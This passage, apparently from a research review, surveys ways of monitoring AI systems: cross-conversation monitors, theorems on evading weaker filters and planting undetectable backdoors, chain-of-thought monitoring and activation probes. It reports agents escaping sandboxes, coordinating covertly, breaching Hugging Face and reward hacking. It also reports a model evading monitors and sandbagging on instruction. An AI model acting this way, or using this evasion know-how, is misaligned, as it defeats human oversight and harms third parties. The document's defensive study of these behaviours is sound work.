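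With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attack campaigns at false positive rates between 2.4% and 3.1%. A standard monitor, which scores each conversation separately, caught 75% at 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the standard one 55%, both at a false positive rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, the new monitor would wrongly refuse about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations to stop campaigns made up of 272 harmful ones. Attacks are probably much rarer than that in real traffic.

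Brown and colleagues say that their monitor doesn't solve the problem, and that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the tasks can still partly succeed. The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variants of the same jailbreak across accounts. The drawback is that the provider has to compare the conversations of many customers who have done nothing wrong.

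### A filter weaker than the model

Filters are usually much smaller than the models they guard, since a filter of the same size would roughly double the computation. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an attacker can, in principle, disguise a request so that the model understands it but the smaller filter does not.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. The maker multiplies two large primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a number *r*. The solution is

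*r*^(2ᵗ) mod *n*

which is what remains after squaring *r* *t* times and dividing by *n*. Cryptographers believe that someone who knows only *n* and *r* must do the *t* squarings one after another, and that extra computers don't help. The maker has a short cut. Knowing *p* and *q*, the maker can replace the exponent 2ᵗ by its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

If *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the slow route takes ten squarings. The short cut divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle *t* is enormous, so the short cut saves almost all the work.

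An attacker can use the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request. In the proof, the encrypted request replaces the random choices used to write an innocent prompt. The finished prompt reads like any other, so refusing gibberish would not block it. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and follow it. A filter that runs much faster than the model lacks the time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

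The theorem assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide something in, and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights. It shows that there could be a model that no such filter can protect, but it doesn't show that any commercial model is like this. The model in the proof searches its prompts for puzzles, which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography often become real ones, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts in which attackers stole over $60 million.

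Ball and colleagues also prove that for every model there is another whose outputs are harmful but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But they construct their own measure of harm for the proof, under which an output is harmful if it contains a puzzle with a harmful solution. Their more realistic example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. A reviewer could read every word and miss the problem. They suggest that in some cases the only way to find out how harmful an action is may be to carry it out.

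Real filters do much better than this worst case. The exchange classifier guarding Claude Opus 4 had only two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, even though it derives from Claude Haiku 3.5, a much smaller model. So the paper's general conclusion that filters outside the model cannot make it safe goes further than the evidence. Its argument for looking inside the model is more persuasive. A monitor that reads activations can use computation the model has already done, which may be one reason probes can flag some attacks that external filters miss. The theorem does not show whether such a monitor would succeed.

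### Testing rarely finds a rare trigger

An output filter checks outputs for harm, but a model with a backdoor may produce nothing harmful until someone triggers the backdoor.

Suppose a share *p* of all inputs would set off the backdoor, and a tester tries *n* inputs at random. The chance that none of them sets it off is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million and *n* is 100,000, the tester has about a 90% chance of missing the backdoor, even if they judge every output perfectly. It would take about three million inputs to reduce that chance to 5%.

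One in a million is also an optimistic assumption for the tester. If the trigger is one particular string of ten lower-case letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities. The attacker can use the trigger at any time, so its rarity in testing doesn't show how often the backdoor will be used.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that testing can fail even when testers choose inputs more cleverly than at random. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier passes the bank's accuracy tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits.

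One of their constructions works on any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a checker that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. If secure signatures exist, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ, so the bank could not feasibly detect the change by testing outputs.

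A bank that had the weights might notice the checker. For two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights, Goldwasser and colleagues show how to hide a backdoor even from that bank. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under assumptions similar to those behind modern cryptography, no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data.

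Having the weights therefore doesn't guarantee finding a backdoor. This doesn't show that inspecting a present-day language model's weights is hopeless, since such models have many layers and developers train all of them. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), an extension of the result to language models relies on a still-impractical way of scrambling programs. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) pursues a stronger guarantee for deeper networks, one that holds regardless of the detector's computing power.

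The bank might try to disable a backdoor without finding it. More training may not work, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged. A version of randomised smoothing neutralises a backdoor if the attacker's changes are small compared with the noise it adds, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes.

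The outlook is better for backdoors that come from poisoned training data, the subject of most research on backdoors in language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, so the training program has to learn the rule from those examples. If it can do so from 1,000 of them, a defender with 1,000 labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker and also resisted reconstruction.

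This argument does not apply to the 2022 constructions, because they work through the weights or the random numbers rather than through labels. The defender also needs the model's weights and known triggers. The triggers are the bigger difficulty, since someone who has tried 100,000 inputs and seen nothing wrong has none to learn from. The result is more useful after an incident or a successful red-teaming exercise has revealed some triggers.

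### What outputs show best

Outputs are still the best evidence of what a system has done. Anthropic's graders assessed the answers to decide whether a jailbreak had worked, and Brown and colleagues knew that splitting up an attack worked because the split attack solved the exercises. A high probe score or suspicious reasoning is a sign that harm may follow, but an output can be the harm itself, such as a confidential contract emailed to a stranger.

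Outputs are better evidence the closer they are to an effect in the world. Pramod and colleagues recommend judging an agent's actions because an attacker's message, whether it comes from the user or a web page, does no damage until the agent acts on it. Outputs are less informative about what a system could have done, since a model that answers poorly may be incapable or may be holding back.

Outsiders can also check effects easily. An auditor can compare the mail server's records with the list of approved recipients, and a supplier can confirm that its contract reached a competitor. Neither needs access to the model's weights, an understanding of what its activations mean, or the developer's permission.

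## What can be learned from an agent's actions and written reasoning?

A mail server's records can prove that an assistant sent a contract to a stranger, but only after it has done so. An agent usually takes many steps before it does any damage. It searches for files, opens some of them, runs code and writes out its reasoning, and the software around the model can record all of this. Monitoring these records may catch a problem before the agent sends the final message, and may also show what the agent was trying to do.

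### What a monitor reads, and when

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, lists the information a monitor may have: the prompt, the agent's actions, its final output, its activations and, in newer models, its chain of thought. A company can add records from outside the agent, such as network logs of which machines contacted which addresses.

Tool calls are the most dependable part of a session's record because the software that carries them out can also log them. They show what the agent did, but the monitor often also needs the conversation to judge whether the agent should have done it. Network logs come from other machines, so they stay accurate even if the agent misreports its work, unless it breaks into those machines too. But they may show only that a computer sent data somewhere.

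The chain of thought is the only part of the record where an agent may state its purpose. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that the company's models often openly wrote down plans to cheat on a task, for example with the words "Let's hack". An agent may also write about an action before taking it, which gives the monitor a little more time.

A monitor can check an agent's action before it runs or afterwards. A blocking monitor holds a tool call until it has checked the call. It has to decide quickly, using only what has happened so far, and every false alarm interrupts someone's work. A monitor that raises alerts afterwards can read the whole session and compare it with other records, but the action has already happened. An alert an hour later is of little use if a contract has leaked, but it could prevent most of the damage from an intrusion that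 takes several days.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate layers. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviews transcripts of its internal AI use after the fact, using models weaker than the ones they monitor.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) points out that blocking safeguards also limit what the company can learn about how a model would act without them. By watching its own staff's agents at work, OpenAI found that one had disabled security alerts because it took a user's instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, to apply to the alerts as well.

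### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened in some detail.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents behind most of the attack ran on what OpenAI calls IM1, a research model it never intended to release. They were supposed to work in sandboxes without access to the internet or to each other. However, the sandboxes could reach an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. The agents exploited vulnerabilities in the service to leave messages for each other and to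 reach the internet themselves.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the software service |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through the service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 4 July | The agents' heavy use of the service causes an outage |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, which clears the message board, but the agents create a new one and regain internet access |
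| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11–12 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity involving credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to a summary of the findings in Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

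The sandbox failed even though OpenAI had tested it. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running on these evaluations, although OpenAI already used them on many of its largest training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. The incident therefore provides very little evidence about how well the monitors work.

Ordinary security monitoring raised the alert that exposed the agents, eight days after they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could have acted much earlier, because one of its teams had seen signs of trouble in late May. But the people who handled the outage in July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. A monitor would not have helped with this, because one of OpenAI's teams had already noticed the signs. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concludes that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation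 must be independent of one another.

### What the agents' reasoning added

The reasoning in the transcripts is worth reading as well as the commands because it records deliberations that a log of commands would not contain. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it might lead to a solution. Another held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because the user had not asked for this, then went ahead after a different agent posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the message board and refused to take part.

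Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but many of them kept working against Hugging Face for days. Their reasoning also showed why they continued. They had found the public version of ExploitGym, which checks that an agent exploited the intended flaw as well as whether the answer is correct, and they were looking for ways to pass this additional check. OpenAI's version didn't include it, so passing it couldn't have improved their scores. An investigator who saw only the commands might have concluded that the agents wanted Hugging Face's data for its own sake.

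Reading an agent's reasoning carries a risk, however, because the reasoning contains the agent's justifications as well as its plans. The agent that received the "GO" message treated it as authorisation. A monitor that accepts such reasoning without checking it could excuse an action it would have flagged if it had seen only the command. The monitor needs to check claims of permission against what the user and the operator wrote.

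It's also hard to read so much text. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million fragments of files on the message board. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 on having AI models analyse it. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the hacks (Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026). The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected them.

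The transcripts may not be completely accurate either. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR found alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skillful alterations. Henry also notes that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's contains evidence from the model's internals, so the investigators depended on what the agents had done and written.

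### OpenAI's four stages

After the incident, OpenAI made monitoring of the chain of thought compulsory for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. On 29 October it described the expanded system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system is a cascade of four stages, each of which spends more computation on fewer cases. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report from the same week, describe how it works:

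- *Activation probes* read the model's activations. OpenAI has set them to catch as many problems as possible, at the price of extra false alarms.
- *A reviewer*, which is another AI model, reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool calls. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.
- *An investigative agent* reconstructs what happened in the cases the reviewer flags. It can read the agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for emergencies, such as an escape from a sandbox, and another for behaviour that researchers should study.
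- *An automated investigation* compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. OpenAI uses this stage for sensitive work.

Traffic from the training runs of OpenAI's most advanced models, and from its employees' use of its coding agent Codex, goes straight to the reviewer without passing through the probes. The reviewer checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

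In the remaining traffic, a problem that the probes miss may not reach any later stage. OpenAI is still studying whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of unflagged traffic.

Suppose the probes miss some new kind of misbehaviour every time. Each case then has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer, and the chance that at least one of *n* cases does so is

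1 − 0.95ⁿ

This comes to about 51% after 14 cases and 90% after 45. A random sample will rarely stop any particular incident, but it can show fairly soon that the probes are missing something, if the reviewer recognises the problem.

The system also has to cover all the traffic it is meant to. Diario TI reports that outside reviewers found coverage gaps when they tested OpenAI's previous system and part of Anthropic's.

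### A replay and a real escape

In August, OpenAI claimed that its monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if they had been running. It later replayed the recorded activity through the expanded system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach.

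OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most serious alerts to pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they can establish that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff would have stopped the agents about an hour after the escape and at least 29 hours before the breach.

But this is the company's own reconstruction, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. While investigating the incident, OpenAI also improved its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, so the replay may have tested the system on the case its developers had studied most closely. The replay is good evidence that OpenAI would catch the same attack again, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a different kind of attack.

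A case from September is more convincing because the monitors caught it live. During training, a model exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its most advanced models while it improved containment. By comparison, the alert that exposed the agents in July came eight days after the first code appeared on Hugging Face's servers.

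Still, one success in September can't show how many incidents the monitors missed. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI could not confidently measure how often an earlier version of its monitor missed misbehaviour in real traffic. This problem is general, because nobody knows how many bad cases real traffic contains. OpenAI partly addresses it by testing the monitors on simulated attacks, where it knows the right answer, and by auditing samples of its internal traffic.

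### When written reasoning is good enough

Two of the four stages depend heavily on the chain of thought, so it matters whether an agent writes down what a monitor needs to know. A chain of thought never fully describes the model's computation, but *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that it doesn't have to. The paper distinguishes faithfulness, or how accurately the text reflects the computation behind an answer, from monitorability, or how well a monitor can use the text to predict something about the agent's behaviour.

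Their example is a model doing a long multiplication. If the model skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in its chain of thought, the text is not completely faithful, but a monitor that can do that step itself can still follow the text easily. Similarly, if the email assistant writes that it will send the contract to the address in the hidden text, a monitor can raise an alarm without any information about how the model came to write that. Monitoring fails only if the relevant information is missing from the text or the monitor can't interpret it.

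Guan and colleagues measure monitorability with a score called g-mean². In its basic form, this is

recall × (1 − false positive rate)

The hypothetical email monitor from the beginning had a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% at its lower threshold, so it scores 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.88. At the higher threshold it scores 0.6 × 0.998, or about 0.60. A monitor that flags either everything or nothing scores 0.

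Some of their tests change one thing about a task and check whether the monitor can detect the effect in the model's reasoning. The model attempts each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. If *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the shares of attempts that show the behaviour in question, the estimated effect is *p*₁ − *p*₀. The researchers originally kept every problem with a positive estimate. But when a change has no effect, the estimate is still positive about half the time by chance. On those problems, the monitor gets a low score for failing to find traces of an effect that doesn't exist.

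The new version uses 60% of the attempts to decide whether the effect is large enough to be credible, and the other 40% to score the monitor. Using the same attempts for both would tend to select problems where luck had exaggerated the effect.

This correction changed one of OpenAI's results. Late in a training run, monitorability had seemed to drop on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. With the new method, fewer than 10% of the problems showed a credible effect, too few to report a score. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging on the test, so there was little left to detect.

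Developers can also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor by penalising thoughts such as "Let's hack" during training. When OpenAI tried this in 2025, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model learned to hide its intent. The company therefore recommends against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought. This means leaving some alarming text in place, because a model that has stopped writing such things may be just as likely to do them.

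### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

Before GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI considered its models' reasoning generally easy to interpret and monitor, but warned that this might not last. In Astra's system card, the safety report released with the model in September 2026, the company reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor. On OpenAI's standard tests, Astra's chain of thought contained less information that would reveal misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

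The tests compare three monitors, all of which receive the agent's inputs. The first also receives its reasoning, the second its actions and outputs, and the third all of these. Astra's decline mainly affects the first monitor. OpenAI uses the third kind in practice, and its researchers say that this still works reliably, although Astra sometimes got past the company's internal monitors in sabotage tests.

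One reason for the decline is that Astra can solve harder problems with little or no written reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was far better than earlier GPT models at mathematics without a chain of thought. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the test material during training, and it couldn't finish testing Astra as an agent.

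Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI measures this by asking a model to follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Unlike Sol, Astra sometimes tried to evade a monitor when it knew the monitor was reading its reasoning.

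This control seems to have a limit. In one test, Astra had to solve extra mathematics problems during other tasks without a monitor noticing. It could solve the problems, but a monitor that saw everything detected this every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't hide reasoning it needs to write down, and that the danger may be largely confined to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring, but the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics, whereas a monitor of real traffic has no advance information about what an agent might be hiding.

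OpenAI's researchers attribute the decline to Astra's greater intelligence rather than to direct training pressure on its reasoning or changes in its architecture. If they are right, the next model will probably be harder to monitor, even if nobody makes a mistake. But the explanation is not settled, because earlier work by OpenAI found that reinforcement learning makes models less able to control their reasoning, whereas Astra's control increased during training. OpenAI expects that a few more declines like this one would significantly reduce its confidence that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

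Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is already a problem. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform without revealing it, Astra succeeded, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. Because Astra was following instructions, the test doesn't show that it sandbags of its own accord.

If a model did hold back effort, a monitor that looks for deception and unauthorised actions might find nothing to flag in its mediocre work. Reading the chain of thought wouldn't help if the model wrote nothing about its effort. Comparing its scores on similar tasks could reveal an odd gap without explaining it. OpenAI is now investigating alternatives to chain-of-thought monitoring, including methods that read the model's activations.

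## What can probes of internal activations detect, and when do they fail?

A model computes activations whether or not it writes down its reasoning, so a probe that reads them can still be useful when the chain of thought is uninformative. OpenAI uses probes as the first stage of its cascade, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published their probe designs. Probes need very little computation, and in their developers' tests the best ones perform nearly as well as a separate language model. However, it is hard to tell what a probe has learned. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests may instead recognise dangerous subjects, and so also flag people who have good reasons to discuss them.

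### Building a linear probe

A linear probe is the simplest kind. Building one that detects hidden instructions in emails takes four steps:

1. Collect emails with and without hidden instructions, and label them 1 and 0.
2. Run each email through the model and record the activations at one layer. Every token has its own list of numbers, so a simple probe uses the average of these lists, *h*.
3. Find weights *w* and a constant *b* for which *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) is close to 1 for the bad emails and close to 0 for the harmless ones. The model's own weights stay the same.
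4. Choose a threshold for *p*, above which the probe raises an alarm.

Here *w*·*h* means multiplying each number in *h* by the matching weight and adding the results. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers per token, and training produced *w* = (2, −1, 1) and *b* = −2. If an email with a hidden instruction has *h* = (1.6, 0.3, 1.1), then

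*w*·*h* + *b* = 3.2 − 0.3 + 1.1 − 2 = 2

and *p* = σ(2), or about 0.88. A harmless email with *h* = (0.4, 0.9, 0.6) gets 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.6 − 2 = −1.5, so *p* is about 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the first email.

A developer can also get *w* by subtracting the average *h* of harmless emails from the average *h* of bad ones. If the bad emails average (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) and the harmless ones (0.5, 1.0, 0.5), the difference is (1, −0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as the *w* above. Researchers call this a difference-in-means probe. It needs few examples and no training program, and several of the studies below use it.

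A probe can't detect something the model doesn't represent. If a model can't tell whether an answer is false, its activations won't show that it is giving a false answer on purpose. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) therefore trains its probes for dishonesty only on questions the model answered correctly when asked directly. This separates the quality of the probe from the model's knowledge.

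The running costs are tiny because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues work out the cost for a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which they take to have 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. Every number needs one multiplication and one addition, so the probe needs

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000

operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

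### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

The email probe scores only complete texts. A chatbot usually shows its answer as it writes, so a probe meant to stop a harmful answer has to give a new score after every token.

Probes that score each token are harder to train because people label whole exchanges. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory equipment. One goes on to explain how to make a weapon and is labeled 1, while the other stays harmless and is labeled 0. Ordinary training applies each answer's label to all its tokens, so the probe sees the same paragraph with opposite labels. It minimizes its training loss by scoring the paragraph at 0.5, although nothing in the paragraph is harmful.

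Cunningham and colleagues' January 2026 paper describes two remedies. The first is to average the raw score, *w*·*h* + *b*, over the last 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 by accident and the other 15 score −2, the average is (8 − 30)/16, or about −1.4, and the probe raises no alarm. A harmful answer should score high for more than one token.

The second remedy changes the loss used in training. Instead of counting every token equally, it gives token *t* the weight

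exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*)

where *z̄*ₜ is the averaged score at that token, the sum runs over all the tokens *s* in the exchange, and *τ* controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. The paper uses *τ* = 1. If three tokens have averaged scores of −2, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.6%.

The probe can now give the harmless opening of a harmful exchange a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score once the harm begins. In a harmless exchange, the weight still falls on the highest-scoring token, so training heavily penalizes a confident false alarm. This suits a system in which a single alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

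Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger, which derives from Claude Haiku 4.5. Each remedy helped on its own, and the two together worked best. Probes that read only some of the layers did worse.

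The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests. The attacks came from a fixed collection, not adaptive attackers. In practice, Anthropic combines its probe with a separate classifier.

### One request in a million tokens

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so a user can put one harmful sentence among several repositories of harmless code.

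A probe that averages over the whole prompt has almost no chance of detecting a short harmful passage in a very long prompt. If 100 harmful tokens each have a raw score of 10 and 900,000 harmless ones each have −1, the average is still about −1. An attention probe computes a weight for each token from the activations, which helps with short prompts. But in a long prompt, even small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can together outweigh the few harmful ones.

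The opposite approach is to use only the highest-scoring token, whose score harmless text can't dilute. But a long prompt has many tokens that could score high by accident. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would still be flagged about 59% of the time. One probe of this type flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study is a compromise that computes a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest. The idea of using the highest average over a sliding window comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who built probes in 2025 to detect high-stakes conversations. Those probes gave one score to a whole text, while Anthropic's score text as it appears.

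Except in one row of the table, the developers trained the probes only on short prompts:

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
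| Selected probe, best ten-token stretch | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. Combining the token scores in a better way works nearly as well and costs very little.

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a combined error measure that weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, the probe scored 2.6%, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7% for the smaller Flash Lite. Kramár and colleagues warn that many of these differences are within the margin of error, and no monitor did best on every test. The probe did especially badly on conversations that become malicious only after several turns, missing 26% of them,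 while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%.

The work informed the probes that Google has since put into Gemini. Like other monitors, probes can lose recall when attackers adapt to them, and the new designs did not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

### Injected instructions and cheating agents

Developers can use the same method to look for anything they can label. In 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues built probes to detect prompt injection by comparing a model's activations before and after it reads outside text. A large change may mean that the text has drawn the model away from the user's task. For the email assistant, this would check the model's reaction to an email as well as the email's wording.

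GAVEL applies rules to several detected concepts instead of relying on a single score for harm. A company could have one detector for confidential contracts and another for messages to outsiders, and raise an alarm only when both fire. An operator can understand and change such a rule without understanding activations. But the rule depends on the accuracy of its detectors, and if two detectors each catch 90% of cases, a rule that requires both to fire could miss almost 20%.

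Probes for reward hacking have attracted more attention since the Hugging Face incident, in which most of the agents engaged in it. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by a shortcut instead of doing the work. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports this behaviour in 50% to 96% of attempts by three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests for agents. Goodfire used the difference in means on simple artificial examples of code to find a direction in the models' activations that accompanies reward hacking, and built probes to detect the behaviour.

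Goodfire claims that its probes catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss and work well beyond their training data. If so, probes could partly compensate when a model like GPT-6 Astra writes reasoning that reveals less to monitors. But Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an independent test would be more convincing. Goodfire also counts recognising a test and copying a remembered solution as reward hacking, so the high rates it reports don't mean that the models were usually tampering with graders.

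To show that the signal is meaningful, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that activate it most strongly. One is about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another is about a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. These passages suggest that the signal has something to do with cheating, but a model can read about cheating without doing it. A probe that responds to the topic could flag an agent whose job is to write a report on reward hacking, unless the probe's training data included such agents as harmless examples.

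The choice of labels can cause similar confusion. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains its monitor on two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on ordinary data and the other entirely on examples of reward hacking. It then tests the monitor on versions whose training data was 5% to 90% reward-hacking examples. As *hacktrace* (2026) points out, the labels identify which version wrote a text. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising traces of fine-tuning, even in an answer that contains no reward hacking.

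Some researchers use probes to discourage reward hacking during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) adapts a Gemini probe design and compares it with a language model judge. Training against a probe resembles penalising a model for suspicious thoughts, which taught OpenAI's model to hide them. A probe used as a training signal changes the behaviour it is supposed to detect, so a low score at the end of training is weaker evidence of honesty than the same score from a probe not used in training.

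Errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results of *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) unsupported, according to a note Mitra added in November 2026. The paper had reported that a probe reading the first few tokens of an answer caught attacks that a separate safety classifier missed.

### A dangerous subject or a dangerous request?

A security team may ask about a piece of malware to analyse it, while a criminal may ask about the same malware to deploy it. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether probes can distinguish such requests. Schwarz collected 450 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic and in a similar form, and used 70 of them in the main test.

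Schwarz built a difference-in-means probe for each of five open models, using 100 harmful requests from a standard collection and 100 everyday ones. He set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests and made no further changes.

Schwarz uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

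| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, pairs | Harmful requests caught (of 70) | Harmless requests blocked (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 | 48 |

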